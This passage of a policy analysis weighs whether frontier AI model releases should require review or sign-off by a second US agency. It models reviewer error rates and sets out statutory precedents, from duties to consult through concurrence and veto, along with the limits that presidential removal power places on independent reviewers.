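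The most visible drawback of a second review is duplicated work. Two agencies need two teams, and a developer may have to prepare two sets of documents and answer the same questions twice. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues studied public-private partnerships in China and found that redundancy among government bodies was associated with higher compliance costs for contractors, though the relationship was not linear. This supports the worry about paperwork, but it does not show how large the burden on an AI developer would be under American rules.

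Shared responsibility can also leave no agency accountable, because if a dangerous model gets through, each agency can point out that the other approved it. American food safety, which involves 15 federal agencies, is an extreme example. Freeman and Rossi cite a 2008 review in which Congress's auditors found inconsistent oversight and poor coordination and concluded that these added to the risks. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, argues that statutes requiring agencies to coordinate may blur lines of accountability and insulate the agencies from the president. She regards this insulation as a problem for presidential control, but a drafter who fears that the White House will dictate both agencies' answers may want some insulation.

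The third drawback is hold-up. Where a statute requires the reviewing agency's concurrence, that agency can demand concessions that have little to do with the question it is reviewing, or give the file low priority.

Much of the delay from adding reviewers comes from holding reviews one after another, as happened with permits for power lines across federal land. Congress told the Department of Energy in 2005 to coordinate the permits, and nine agencies signed an agreement in 2006, but applicants still had to go from one agency to the next. In 2009, the agencies signed a new agreement with a single record, clear timelines and one integrated review. Freeman and Rossi present the change as a way to save time but don't give figures for the savings. Running two 30-day reviews at the same time instead of in sequence would cut the total from 60 days to 30.

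A new duty to consult should get neither credit nor blame for contacts that would have happened anyway. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip* reports that the average American law gives authority to almost three executive agencies, and that most joint policymaking is voluntary. If CAISI and the NSA already exchange their results on every model, a statute requiring this mainly adds a record and a deadline. The statute matters more when one agency would rather not consult the other.

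### Counting both kinds of error

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) provides a way to compare these benefits and drawbacks. People who judge projects sometimes reject good ones and accept bad ones, and how an organization combines their judgments affects which errors it makes. The paper calls an organization a hierarchy if a project needs approval at each level, and a polyarchy if any one of several decision-makers can approve it alone.

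Suppose one reviewer passes 90% of safe releases and 20% of unsafe ones, and a second reviewer is equally accurate and makes errors independently of the first. These figures are hypothetical because no one has published error rates for government reviews of frontier models.

| Arrangement | Safe releases that pass | Unsafe releases that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% |
| Both must approve | 81% | 4% |
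| Either can approve | 99% | 36% |

The second line is each rate multiplied by itself (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). The third line applies when a developer refused by one agency can go to another and needs only one approval. Adding an agency can therefore make review stricter or looser, depending on whether its approval is an extra requirement or an alternative to the first agency's.

Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 releases (5%) are unsafe. A single reviewer stops 40 of the unsafe releases and wrongly blocks 95 safe ones. A second required sign-off stops 8 more unsafe releases and wrongly blocks 85.5 more safe ones. Ignoring delay, the second sign-off is worthwhile only if an unsafe release does more than about 10.7 times (85.5 ÷ 8) as much harm as wrongly blocking a safe one.

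The first reviewer blocks about 2.4 safe releases for each unsafe one it stops. The second reviewer does worse with the same skill because the first has already removed most of the unsafe releases. Of the 865 releases that remain, only 10 are unsafe.

The general formula is short. If *q* is the share of releases that are unsafe, *s* the chance that one reviewer passes a safe release and *u* the chance that one reviewer passes an unsafe release, then:

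break-even ratio = [(1 − *q*) ÷ *q*] × [*s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *u*(1 − *u*)]

The result depends heavily on *q*. With the same reviewers, the break-even ratio is about 56 if 1% of releases are unsafe, and 2.25 if 20% are. A rule that sends every minor update to a second agency therefore needs a much greater potential harm to justify it than a rule limited to models that already show worrying capabilities. The harm from an unsafe release matters just as much, and may be far above the break-even point for open weights that could help someone start an epidemic, but far below it for a hosted model that the developer can withdraw the same day.

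A drafter could also consider making the lead agency stricter instead of adding another agency. Suppose that a reviewer gives each release a risk score, and that the scores of safe and unsafe releases form two bell curves of equal width. If a single reviewer became strict enough to pass only 81% of safe releases, it would still pass about 11% of unsafe ones, compared with 4% for the independent pair. The pair does better because the second reviewer adds separate evidence, while a stricter reviewer only applies a higher bar to the original evidence.

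Evaluation takes money and time, which *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) takes into account in working out how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require. In the example, the second reviewer stops one additional unsafe release for every 125 releases. Stopping it must prevent at least as much harm as the 125 delays and the wrongly blocked releases cause together. If each delay does a tenth as much harm as a wrongful block, the break-even ratio rises from 10.7 to about 23. A tenth may be too low for models that competitors overtake within months.

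### When both agencies make the same mistake

The figure of 4% assumes that the two reviewers err independently. Two agencies that read the same company report or run the same test will often miss the same danger. A correlation, *r*, can represent this. It is 0 when the reviewers' judgments are independent and 1 when they always agree. If *p* is the chance that one reviewer passes a release, the chance that both do is:

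P(both pass) = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

At *r* = 0.5, the pair passes 85.5% of safe releases and 12% of unsafe ones. Per 1,000 releases, adding the second reviewer stops 4 unsafe releases instead of 8, and wrongly blocks about 43 safe ones instead of 85.5. Both the gain and the loss halve, so the break-even ratio is still about 10.7.

The second agency still takes just as long to examine each release, but it now stops one additional unsafe release in every 250. If a delay does a tenth as much harm as a wrongful block, the break-even ratio rises to about 36. The pair also loses most of its advantage over a single stricter reviewer. Under the bell-curve assumption, a single reviewer who passed 85.5% of safe releases would pass about 14% of unsafe ones, little more than the pair's 12%.

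The ratio stays at 10.7 only if the correlation is the same for safe and unsafe releases. Agencies could easily miss the same dangers but disagree at random about harmless models. If *r* is 0.5 for unsafe releases and 0 for safe ones, the second agency wrongly blocks as many safe releases as an independent reviewer would but stops only half as many unsafe ones, so the ratio doubles to about 21.

NASA's space shuttle program shows how a whole organization can come to share a blind spot. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, Heimann (1993) examined how far NASA's structure contributed to the 1986 loss of Challenger. He extended Landau's work into a theory of reliable organizations that covers both unsafe launches and unnecessary delays. Each additional required approval makes an unsafe launch less likely but an unnecessary delay more likely.

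More sign-offs might not have prevented the loss of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. Engineers and managers saw hot gas eroding the seals in the booster rockets before the Challenger accident, and foam breaking off and striking the spacecraft before Columbia was lost in 2003. In both cases they gradually came to treat the damage as acceptable, and another official who had learned to read the evidence the same way would probably have signed too.

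Engineers call the equivalent problem in machines a common cause failure, meaning a single event that disables several backups together. In 1989, one engine of a United Airlines jet broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems, a combination that the industry had considered impossible. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA paper, states that no amount of redundancy can reduce the chance of failure below the chance of a common cause failure. If every agency relies on the same test, which misses a tenth of unsafe models, and none has another way to find them, then that tenth will pass no matter how many agencies sign off.

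A reviewing agency needs its own source of evidence more than it needs to be a separate institution. The NSA or HHS would add little to a CAISI evaluation by reading the summary and agreeing with it.

Missed deadlines can weaken a second review in the same way. If the agencies judge independently, silence counts as agreement, and the reviewing agency misses half of its deadlines at random, the pair passes 85.5% of safe releases and 12% of unsafe ones, the same rates as at *r* = 0.5. An understaffed agency with independent judgment may therefore protect the public no better than a well-staffed one that tends to repeat the lead agency's mistakes.

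### When each agency relies on the other

Reviewers may work less hard when they know someone else is also checking. The lead agency may check less thoroughly because it expects the reviewing agency to find any problem, while the reviewing agency assumes that the lead agency has already done a thorough check.

If one careful reviewer passes 20% of unsafe releases and two careless reviewers each independently pass 45%, both careless reviewers will pass 0.45 × 0.45, or just over 20%, of the unsafe releases. If their individual rates are any higher, the pair lets through more unsafe releases than the careful reviewer would, and the public also pays for the second review. If their judgments are correlated at *r* = 0.5, the pair does worse than the careful reviewer once each passes more than about 31%.

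The effect of a second review depends on which agency becomes less careful. If the lead agency stays careful and the reviewing agency approves everything, 20% of unsafe releases still pass, and the second review wastes only time and money. Safety suffers if having a second reviewer makes the lead agency careless. The reviewing agency can prevent this by checking the lead agency's work as well as the model. Freeman and Rossi note that consultation can let agencies monitor each other on behalf of Congress.

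In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) used game theory to examine when a political principal, such as Congress, should give the same task to several agencies. The agencies in his model have their own policy goals and choose how hard to work. Redundancy can help the principal when the agencies' goals differ from the principal's. It helps less if even one agency has roughly the same goals as the principal, and several agencies may then do worse than one because each leaves the work to the others.

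Ting's result implies that distrust of an agency is a better reason than caution to add a second one. If Congress thinks that Commerce cares too much about exports and the NSA too much about intelligence, requiring both to sign off may bring the outcome closer to what Congress wants. If it already trusts CAISI to put safety first, giving CAISI more money may help more than requiring another agency's sign-off.

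Ting also finds that redundancy can be unnecessary if the principal can take the task away from an agency that performs badly. Congress can do that by statute, but it is rarely easy because, as Freeman and Rossi point out, committees, interest groups and the agencies themselves defend existing assignments of power.

Agencies are more likely to review carefully when they answer different questions. If Commerce must find that a release is acceptable overall, and the NSA must state in writing whether the model can break into a defined kind of network, the NSA cannot assume that Commerce has already done the NSA's part. But a danger that neither question covers may go unreviewed. For example, both agencies might miss a model's ability to help terrorists plan a physical attack on a power station without hacking.

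### Opinions that improve a release

In the model, every review ends in yes or no, but many useful opinions are "yes, if you change this". Wildlife agencies, for instance, ask for changes to projects far more often than they stop them. A reviewer of a frontier model might ask for a stronger filter, a smaller first group of users or another week of testing on one capability.

Conditions of this kind make a mistaken objection less harmful. Suppose the developer of a safe model loses only a fifth as much by meeting an unnecessary request as it would from an outright block. If the same requests would make the unsafe models safe, the break-even ratio falls from 10.7 to about 2.1, not counting delay. Not every request will work, and some fixes, like the new filter on Fable, have drawbacks.

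A reviewing agency can also improve releases without raising any objections. Freeman and Rossi observe that agencies often anticipate each other's decisions and adjust their own to avoid friction. Developers can do the same. If a company knows that biologists at HHS will test its next model, it may test the model for biological risks itself and fix what it finds. The agency would then have few formal objections to raise, even though most of its effect came before the review. An agency that approved everything unread would have the same record, so a low number of objections is not enough to judge whether a review works.

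The model also holds each reviewer's skill constant, but agencies can learn from each other. Freeman and Rossi describe how the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, after decades of working at arm's length, wrote joint standards for vehicle emissions and fuel economy. Their staff formed joint technical teams, pooled data and examined each other's methods for estimating costs and benefits. The highway agency revised parts of its model after seeing new research from the environmental agency, but each agency kept its own model.

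This learning can outweigh the loss of independence it brings. Suppose that cooperation raises the share of safe releases that each reviewer passes from 90% to 93% and cuts the share of unsafe ones from 20% to 15%, but leaves their judgments correlated at *r* = 0.5. The pair then passes about 90% of safe releases and 9% of unsafe ones. It blocks barely more safe releases than the original single reviewer did and lets through less than half as many unsafe ones. With smaller improvements, the second agency would again have to be justified by the harm it prevents.

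Whether two agencies have overlapping authority is a separate choice from whether they coordinate, and *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2019) warns against conflating the two. For frontier models, a drafter could give CAISI and the NSA the same question about cyber risk but have each write down its provisional answer before seeing the other's. The agencies would then exchange evidence and revise their answers. This keeps their judgments separate at the start, when a shared mistake would do the most damage, and still lets each learn from the other. It also records which agency changed its answer and why. The exchange might take a few more days and would be wasted on models that both agencies had already found harmless, so the rule could require it only when their first answers differ or either agency reports a serious risk.

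## The legal force of a second agency's view, from comment to veto

When two agencies share all their evidence and still disagree, the governing statute determines whose view prevails. Congress has set rules that vary by field, and the table lists them roughly from the weakest role for the reviewing agency to the strongest.

| Role | Statute | The reviewing agency's question | What the lead agency may do if it disagrees |
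|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | National Environmental Policy Act, section 102(2)(C); Clean Air Act, section 309 | How would this action affect the environment? | Go ahead |
| Required report | Bank Merger Act | Would this merger harm competition? | Approve the merger and risk a lawsuit |
| Partly binding opinion | Controlled Substances Act, section 201(b) | What are the medical and scientific facts about this drug? | Choose how strictly to control the drug, within limits set by those facts |
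| Binding conditions | Federal Power Act, sections 4(e) and 18 | What must this dam do to protect federal land or let fish pass? | Refuse the license, or issue it with the conditions |
| Concurrence | Atomic Energy Act, section 57b | Would this technology transfer harm US interests? | Nothing, until the reviewing agency agrees |
| Veto | Clean Water Act, section 404(c) | Would this dumping do unacceptable harm? | Nothing, once the reviewing agency has prohibited it |
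| Several keys | Federal Deposit Insurance Act, section 13(c)(4)(G) | Does this bank failure endanger the financial system? | Nothing, unless every key holder agrees |

### Comments on environmental harm

The National Environmental Policy Act requires a federal agency to write a detailed statement before it takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment. Under section 102(2)(C), it must first "consult with and obtain the comments of" any federal agency with legal authority or special expertise on the effects involved. The comments go to the president and the public along with the statement.

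As part of this process, Section 309 of the Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to comment in writing on other agencies' major actions and publish its comments. If EPA finds an action unsatisfactory for public health, welfare or the environment, it must refer the matter to the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office. The lead agency can still go ahead. In Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council (1989), the Supreme Court held that the environmental policy act requires agencies to make informed decisions but doesn't prohibit unwise ones.

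Comments matter more when someone sues. In the 1970s, New York planned Westway, a highway that would run through new landfill along Manhattan's Hudson River shore. The environmental statement described the water between the old piers as almost lifeless, but sampling in 1979 and 1980 found young striped bass sheltering there in winter. EPA and two federal wildlife agencies objected to the landfill, but the Army Corps of Engineers issued the permit in 1981. A federal court blocked the project, and in 1983 an appeals court largely agreed, reasoning that judges may distrust a statement whose writers apparently ignored the contrary views of expert agencies. The city and state gave up on Westway in 1985.

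The comments did not bind the Corps, but they gave the judges a reason to doubt its evidence. Judges now have less room to act on such doubts, because the Supreme Court told them in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County (2025) to defer substantially to agencies on what an environmental impact statement must contain.

### How courts read "consult"

Courts enforce a duty to consult, but they don't require the agency to follow the advice it receives. In 2005, Congress told the Department of Energy to study congested power lines "in consultation with affected States". The department met some state officials and invited comments from everyone. In California Wilderness Coalition v. Department of Energy (2011), a federal appeals court ruled that this was not consultation, because the department had not exchanged information and views with the states before it reached its conclusions.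 The court threw out the study and the power line corridors based on it.

Another appeals court reached a similar result in Campanale & Sons v. Evans (2002), a case about lobster fishing. The Commerce Department had to consult regional fishery councils before it restricted traps. The court rejected the department's argument that the councils could have commented on the draft rule. Any member of the public could have done that, and the court held that Congress must have meant something more by requiring consultation.

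Under these rulings, an agency that must consult another has to do so early and with enough information for a useful answer, but it does not have to agree with that answer. The rulings would help CISA little in a dispute with the NSA over the threshold for covered frontier models, because the duty to consult on it comes from an executive order. Such orders usually disclaim any right that a court could enforce, and agencies that answer to the same president rarely sue each other. A drafter who wants the consultation to take place would have to write its steps into the statute, including which test results the lead agency must hand over and when.

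### A required report on bank mergers

Under the Bank Merger Act, a banking regulator that receives a merger application must "request a report on the competitive factors involved from the Attorney General". The Attorney General has 30 days to answer, or 10 in an emergency. The regulator can skip the report if it finds that it must act immediately to prevent a bank's probable failure.

The regulator may approve a merger despite an adverse report. In 1961, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, approved a merger between two of Philadelphia's largest banks, although the Attorney General, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had warned that it would harm competition. The Justice Department sued, and in 1963 the Supreme Court held the merger unlawful.

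Congress strengthened the Attorney General's position in 1966. If the Justice Department now sues within the waiting period after an approval, usually 30 days, the merger stops automatically unless the court orders otherwise. A regulator can ignore the report with little consequence, but the banks know that the Justice Department can sue them. The NSA has no comparable power over a model release. If Commerce ignored its adverse opinion, the NSA could appeal to the White House but could not ask a judge to stop the release.

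### Medical findings that bind the Attorney General

Drug scheduling is the closest example of a reviewing agency having expert authority over part of a decision. The Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs into five schedules, with the strictest controls in Schedule I. The Attorney General decides each drug's schedule and has delegated most of this work to the Justice Department's Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Before starting the ordinary procedure to control a drug, the Attorney General must ask the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for a scientific and medical evaluation.

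Under *21 USC 811*, HHS's recommendations are "binding on the Attorney General as to such scientific and medical matters". If HHS recommends against controlling a drug, the Attorney General may not control it. HHS can therefore veto a new control but cannot impose one. Marks (2025) traces this division to doctors and scientists who feared giving law enforcement the final decision. During the 1970 debate, a congressman assured them that the binding language addressed their concern.

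The statute's wording proved unclear when applied to marijuana. A drug with a "currently accepted medical use" cannot stay in Schedule I, but Congress did not specify whether accepted use is a medical fact, on which HHS's view binds DEA, or a legal conclusion, on which it does not. In August 2023, HHS recommended moving marijuana to Schedule III, based on a new two-part test of whether practitioners widely use the drug under state programs and whether credible science supports at least one use. According to FDA Law Blog, HHS found that 30,000 practitioners were authorized to recommend marijuana to more than six million patients. Marijuana had failed DEA's own five-part test.

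Then-Attorney General Merrick Garland took the question to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch. In an April 2024 opinion, summarized in Iowa Medical Marijuana's *DEA Cannabis Scheduling*, the office found that DEA's test for accepted medical use was too narrow and that HHS's was sufficient. It also found that HHS's conclusion about accepted medical use did not bind DEA, but that the underlying scientific findings did until DEA opened formal rulemaking.

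The word "binding" thus covered fewer questions and a shorter period than a reader of the statute might expect. The office that interpreted it is part of the lead agency's own department. In an August 2026 brief, DEA (2026) accepted that the legal opinion bound it to treat its own five-part test as insufficient. It defended HHS's test as legally sufficient but noted that the test itself did not bind DEA.

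#### The way around HHS

In April 2026, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche moved some marijuana to Schedule III without using the ordinary procedure. Another part of the statute lets the Attorney General schedule a drug as international treaties require, "without regard to" the usual findings and procedures. DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), which contains the order, interprets this to mean that he did not have to ask HHS for anything.

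A federal appeals court had ruled otherwise in 1977. It held that the Attorney General must still consult HHS when more than one schedule would satisfy the treaty, because Congress had cared so much about preserving HHS's role. DEA objects in a footnote that the court relied on legislative history over plain text, and argues that HHS's 2023 letter satisfied the requirement anyway.

HHS's opinion still influenced the outcome. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026), Blanche thought several schedules were legally possible and chose the one closest to HHS's findings. But his order covers only marijuana in federally approved medicines or under a state medical license, and the rest stays in Schedule I. HHS had not drawn this distinction, as NORML's *Justice Department Moves to Federally Reschedule State-Approved Medical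 Cannabis Products* (2026) notes. Opponents of the order have sued, and final briefs are due in February 2027 under the schedule both sides proposed, according to Legal 500's *The Week In Weed* (2026).

For all other marijuana, the ordinary procedure continues. A DEA judge heard eleven days of testimony that ended in July 2026, then paused the case in September over a new report by Congress's auditors. *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (Angell, 2026) reported that the parties filed final briefs in early November and were still waiting for the judge's recommendation. HHS took less than eleven months to answer President Biden's request for a review. More than three years have passed since HHS answered, so most of the delay came after it had finished its review.

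#### How often the opinion prevails

The auditors' report provides rare figures on a reviewing agency's record, which High Times' *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork* summarizes. The auditors examined 208 substances on which DEA had acted between 2020 and 2025. The law required an HHS evaluation for 95 of them. DEA had made a final decision on 84 of those 95 and followed HHS in every case.

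Perfect agreement could mean that HHS's findings constrain DEA, that most cases are easy, or that HHS tells DEA what it wants to hear. In *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers* (2025), Marks leans toward a version of the last explanation, arguing that DEA has in practice taken over powers that Congress gave to HHS. The auditors found that neither agency had complete written procedures for its part of the work, which makes the explanations hard to tell apart. It matters just as much to a drafter that the law required no HHS evaluation for 113 of the 208 substances, since DEA can use faster routes such as temporary emergency scheduling.

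HHS's comments can change the result even on an emergency route, where the Attorney General only has to consider them. In 2026, DEA proposed emergency controls on 7-hydroxymitragynine, an opioid that occurs in small amounts in the kratom plant. HHS recommended limits that would cover concentrated products but exclude those with natural traces, such as a threshold of one milligram per gram for solid products. DEA agreed to issue a new notice with HHS's thresholds, according to a Justice Department statement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States* (2026). HHS could not compel this change, but it had a more precise answer to a question that DEA needed to settle.

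### Conditions that a dam license must contain

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses private and local hydropower dams. When a dam stands on a federal reservation, such as a national forest or tribal land, section 4(e) of the Federal Power Act requires the license to contain the conditions that the department in charge of the reservation "shall deem necessary" to protect the land. Section 18 lets the Interior or Commerce Department prescribe fishways, the ladders and channels that fish use to pass a dam.

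FERC long treated conditions of the first kind as advice. When it renewed a license for a water project in southern California that crossed tribal reservations, it rejected or changed several of Interior's conditions. The Supreme Court held in Escondido Mutual Water Company v. La Jolla Band of Mission Indians (1984) that FERC could not do this. If FERC considers a condition unreasonable, it may explain why, but an appeals court decides whether the condition is lawful. The Court also limited Interior's power to reservations that contained part of the project, which excluded nearby reservations that lost water to it.

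In a later case, City of Tacoma v. FERC (2006), an appeals court held that FERC could not disregard Interior's conditions just because they missed a deadline FERC itself had set. If Congress wants a reviewing agency's power to lapse after 60 days, it has to put that deadline in the statute.

Congress softened the system in 2005 by letting applicants demand a quick hearing on disputed facts and propose a cheaper alternative, which the reviewing agency must accept if it protects the land or fish well enough. The agency still decides how much protection is necessary but can't insist on a more expensive way to provide it.

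The stakes are high for both rivers and dam owners. *The Decline of the Hydropower Czar and the Rise of Agency Pluralism*, a law review article on how courts read these provisions, notes that licensed dams often influence a river's flow more than anything else in its watershed. Marten Law's *Hydropower relicensing set to triple prompting push for reform* reports that up to eleven federal agencies take part in renewing a license, and that owners applied to surrender 41 licenses over a decade, largely because of the time and expense. The law firm also blames the number of statutes and the public participation rules, so these figures do not isolate the effect of binding conditions.

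#### Evidence from hydropower licenses

Hydropower has also produced some of the best evidence on whether outside agencies change a lead agency's decisions. The Electric Consumers Protection Act of 1986 required FERC to give fish, wildlife and recreation equal consideration with power. It also gave more legal force to the recommendations of state and federal wildlife agencies, which FERC must now adopt unless it finds that they conflict with the Federal Power Act. If FERC rejects a recommendation, it must publish its reasons.

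An agency tends to neglect duties outside its main mission, and Congress cannot check every license. But Congress can give other agencies the right to press the neglected duty, much as lobbyists would. *Public Agencies As Lobbyists* (DeShazo and Freeman, 2005) tested this idea by comparing FERC's licensing decisions before and after the 1986 act. It found that FERC gave more weight to environmental protection once the wildlife agencies had more leverage.

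A comparison over time cannot show that those agencies caused the whole change, because the same act also changed FERC's own instructions. *Testing theories of agency behavior* (2001) analyzes 933 individual recommendations that fish and wildlife agencies made for 72 dams whose licenses FERC renewed between 1980 and 1996. The 1986 act substantially altered FERC's decisions, but the arrival of the Clinton administration had a mixed effect.

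Together, the studies are good evidence that a statute can give a reviewing agency real influence, even when the lead agency makes the final decision. They do not show that the licenses were better overall, which would require weighing the benefit to rivers against the lost power and added expense. FERC also licensed many similar projects, so agencies and applicants could learn which requests would succeed. That learning may be harder with frontier models, which are released less often and change more from one to the next.

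### Concurrence in nuclear technology transfers

An American company that wants to help build a reactor abroad may need permission from the Secretary of Energy to share its technology. Under section 57b of the Atomic Energy Act, the Secretary must first determine that the activity will not be "inimical to the interest of the United States". Before making that determination, the Secretary must consult the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Departments of Commerce and Defense, and can proceed over their objections, but must obtain the State Department's concurrence.

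Congress anticipated possible delays, and in 1978 it told the Department of Energy to agree on procedures with the other agencies. These had to set express deadlines for the agencies' views, name the officials responsible for meeting them, and provide a way to settle disagreements. The statute does not treat the State Department's silence as agreement, so if State does not answer, Energy must keep asking or take the dispute to the White House.

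The public may learn little from a concurrence, as the approvals for nuclear technology sales to Saudi Arabia show. By early 2019, Energy had approved seven authorizations for companies that hoped to sell the kingdom nuclear technology, including one granted 16 days after Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018. State had to agree to each, but Energy kept the approvals from the public at the companies' request, and Congress learned the dates only after months of asking. Outsiders can infer that State agreed, but not what risks it considered or whether it asked for changes. Requiring a concurrence can stop a bad decision even if the reasons aren't published, but without those reasons outsiders have no way to judge a decision that both agencies got wrong.

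Courts treat "concur" very differently from "consult". Under a federal gambling law, the Interior Department may allow a casino on newly acquired tribal land after it consults state and local officials, but only if the state's governor concurs. In 2001, Interior favored a casino that three tribes wanted to open at a Wisconsin dog track, but the governor ended the plan by refusing to concur. The tribes argued that the Constitution did not allow a governor to block a federal decision. An appeals court disagreed in Lac Courte Oreilles Band v. United States (2004), because Congress may make a federal power depend on someone else's consent.

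The governor did not have to prove that Interior was wrong about the casino. He opposed more gambling in the state, and the law did not limit his reasons for refusing. If the NSA had a right to concur in AI releases without set criteria, it could likewise refuse because it wanted to keep using a model's capabilities before foreign governments learned of them. Section 57b reduces this problem by requiring a stated finding, although "the interest of the United States" is broad enough to cover almost any objection.

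### EPA's veto over landfill permits

Anyone who wants to fill a wetland or stream generally needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. Section 404(c) of the Clean Water Act lets EPA prohibit the use of a site "whenever" it determines that the fill would have an "unacceptable adverse effect" on water supplies, fisheries, wildlife or recreation. EPA must first consult the Corps, give notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and publish its reasons.

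EPA issued 14 of these vetoes between 1972 and January 2023. The fourteenth restricted waste disposal from the proposed Pebble mine in Alaska. The Corps authorizes tens of thousands of activities a year, so formal vetoes are extremely rare, though some applicants surely changed or dropped their plans to avoid one.

In 2007, the Corps issued a permit for the Spruce No. 1 coal mine in West Virginia, which would bury several miles of streams under rock. Four years later, EPA withdrew its consent to most of the disposal sites. The company objected that EPA had waited too long, but in Mingo Logan Coal Company v. EPA (2013), an appeals court held that the word "whenever" in the statute meant Congress had set no time limit. The same court accepted EPA's scientific reasons in 2016.

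A veto that never expires lets an agency act on evidence that appears after approval, but a permit holder can never be fully sure of keeping the permit, as Anthropic discovered with Fable under a different law. For hosted models, a drafter could keep the late veto but require new evidence to use it, so that a developer would not lose a model merely because officials changed their minds.

### Several keys over one weekend in March 2023

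When a bank fails, the FDIC normally has to choose the method that costs its insurance fund least, which can leave large depositors with losses. An exception requires a written recommendation from at least two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board. The Treasury Secretary must then determine, in consultation with the president, that following the rule would seriously harm the economy or financial stability.

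Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday, March 10, 2023. By Sunday evening, both boards had voted unanimously, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen had consulted President Biden and signed the determination, and the government had announced that all depositors would have their money on Monday. The decision also covered Signature Bank, which state officials closed that Sunday. The FDIC later estimated the cost of protecting the uninsured depositors at about $16 billion and recovered it through a charge on other banks.

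Three institutions thus agreed on an exceptional step in about two days. Their staff already worked together, each had people authorized to vote over the weekend, and everyone expected withdrawals to spread when banks reopened. The statute also required little documentation from them beforehand. Instead, Congress's auditors must review every such determination afterward and report on it.

The same conditions made the three approvals weak protection against a shared mistake. All three bodies considered the same question with much the same information, and each could see that the others were about to agree. If a statute had required Commerce, the NSA and CISA to jointly approve the June 12 letter to Anthropic, they could have done so in a day. The extra signatures would have shown that more officials accepted responsibility, but they might not have added evidence.

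### When the president directs both agencies

The president can fire the heads of Energy, State, Justice and HHS at will, and so can in practice settle most disputes between them. To limit that control, Congress long had the option of giving a power to a commission whose members the president could remove only for a reason such as neglect of duty. FERC and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission follow this design.

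The Supreme Court largely closed that route on June 29, 2026. In Trump v. Slaughter, it voted 6–3 to uphold President Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), overruling a 1935 precedent. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the president must be able to remove officials who exercise presidential power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court* (2026).

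The ruling directly concerns only the FTC. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes similar removal protections at dozens of agencies, including FERC, as being on "precarious legal footing". The Court treated issuing binding rules, deciding cases and suing in the government's name as executive powers. A commission that could block a developer from releasing a model would almost certainly exercise executive power too.

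The Federal Reserve is the main exception. In Trump v. Cook, decided the same day, the Court upheld the protection of the Fed's governors because of the country's distinct tradition of central banking. The bank rescue procedure therefore still requires approval from one body whose members the president cannot dismiss at will. No comparable tradition exists for AI, so a drafter should not expect courts to create a similar exception for it.

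Marijuana rescheduling shows how presidential direction can affect a second agency's opinion. *Marijuana Rescheduling Temporarily Paused* (National Law Review, 2026) recounts that Trump ordered the Attorney General in December 2025 to move the drug to Schedule III. HHS had recommended the move under a different president, so it was not responding to Trump's order. But DEA, which had long applied a stricter test, now argued HHS's side. At the 2026 hearing, most of the challenge to the science came from seven outside parties that opposed the change. When the president has already chosen an outcome, giving outsiders a right to contest the evidence may provide a better check than requiring another department's signature.

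A statute still limits a president who controls both agencies. He can dismiss an HHS secretary who gives an unwelcome answer, but the replacement must sign a finding that a court may compare with the evidence. Dismissing someone also takes time and attracts attention. The hydropower figures offer some support for this, since the 1986 act affected FERC's decisions more clearly than a change of president did. However, FERC's members had legal protection against dismissal at the time, so the effect might be weaker today. Often the president will have no opinion, and the agencies' missions and expertise will determine their answers. The exceptions are likely to be the most consequential releases, such as Fable, where Trump personally approved the decision to cut off access.

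Congress can also strengthen a reviewing commission without protecting its members from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members for any decision, which would give the Senate leverage because it can withhold confirmations. Another option is to require a supermajority vote on a commission divided between the parties, so that at least one member of the minority party must agree. Either rule could leave the commission unable to act. A few empty seats could then block every new model if releases required the commission's approval, or let every model through if only restrictions required it.

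The law still leaves a narrow opening for a more independent reviewer. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) quotes the Court as leaving intact its earlier view of an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". A body that only tested models and published its findings might fit that description, but one with a veto would not. Congress might then have to choose between a reviewer that can stop a release and one the president cannot fire, though no court has yet ruled on such a body.

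## Endangered species consultation: the procedure and its record

The federal wildlife agencies cannot forbid another agency's project, and the president can dismiss the officials who run them. Yet lead agencies rarely go against the advice the wildlife agencies give under section 7(a)(2) of the Endangered Species Act. Researchers have counted the results of more than 185,000 consultations under this provision, probably the most complete record for any US requirement that one agency consult another.

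The statute, reprinted in govinfo's *Title 16—Conservation § 1536*, requires every federal agency to "insure" that nothing it carries out, funds or authorizes is likely to jeopardize a protected species or ruin habitat designated as critical for one. The agency must do this "in consultation with" the department responsible for the species. Interior's Fish and Wildlife Service (FWS) covers land and freshwater species, and Commerce's National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) covers most sea life and salmon. The section applies to a private project only if the project needs federal permission or money.

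### From the first question to a written opinion

Suppose someone asks the Army Corps of Engineers for a permit to build a dock on a river that protected salmon use. The Corps first decides whether the dock "may affect" the salmon. Even a slight or beneficial effect counts, but the Corps makes this decision alone. If it finds no effect, it can issue the permit without consulting the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS).

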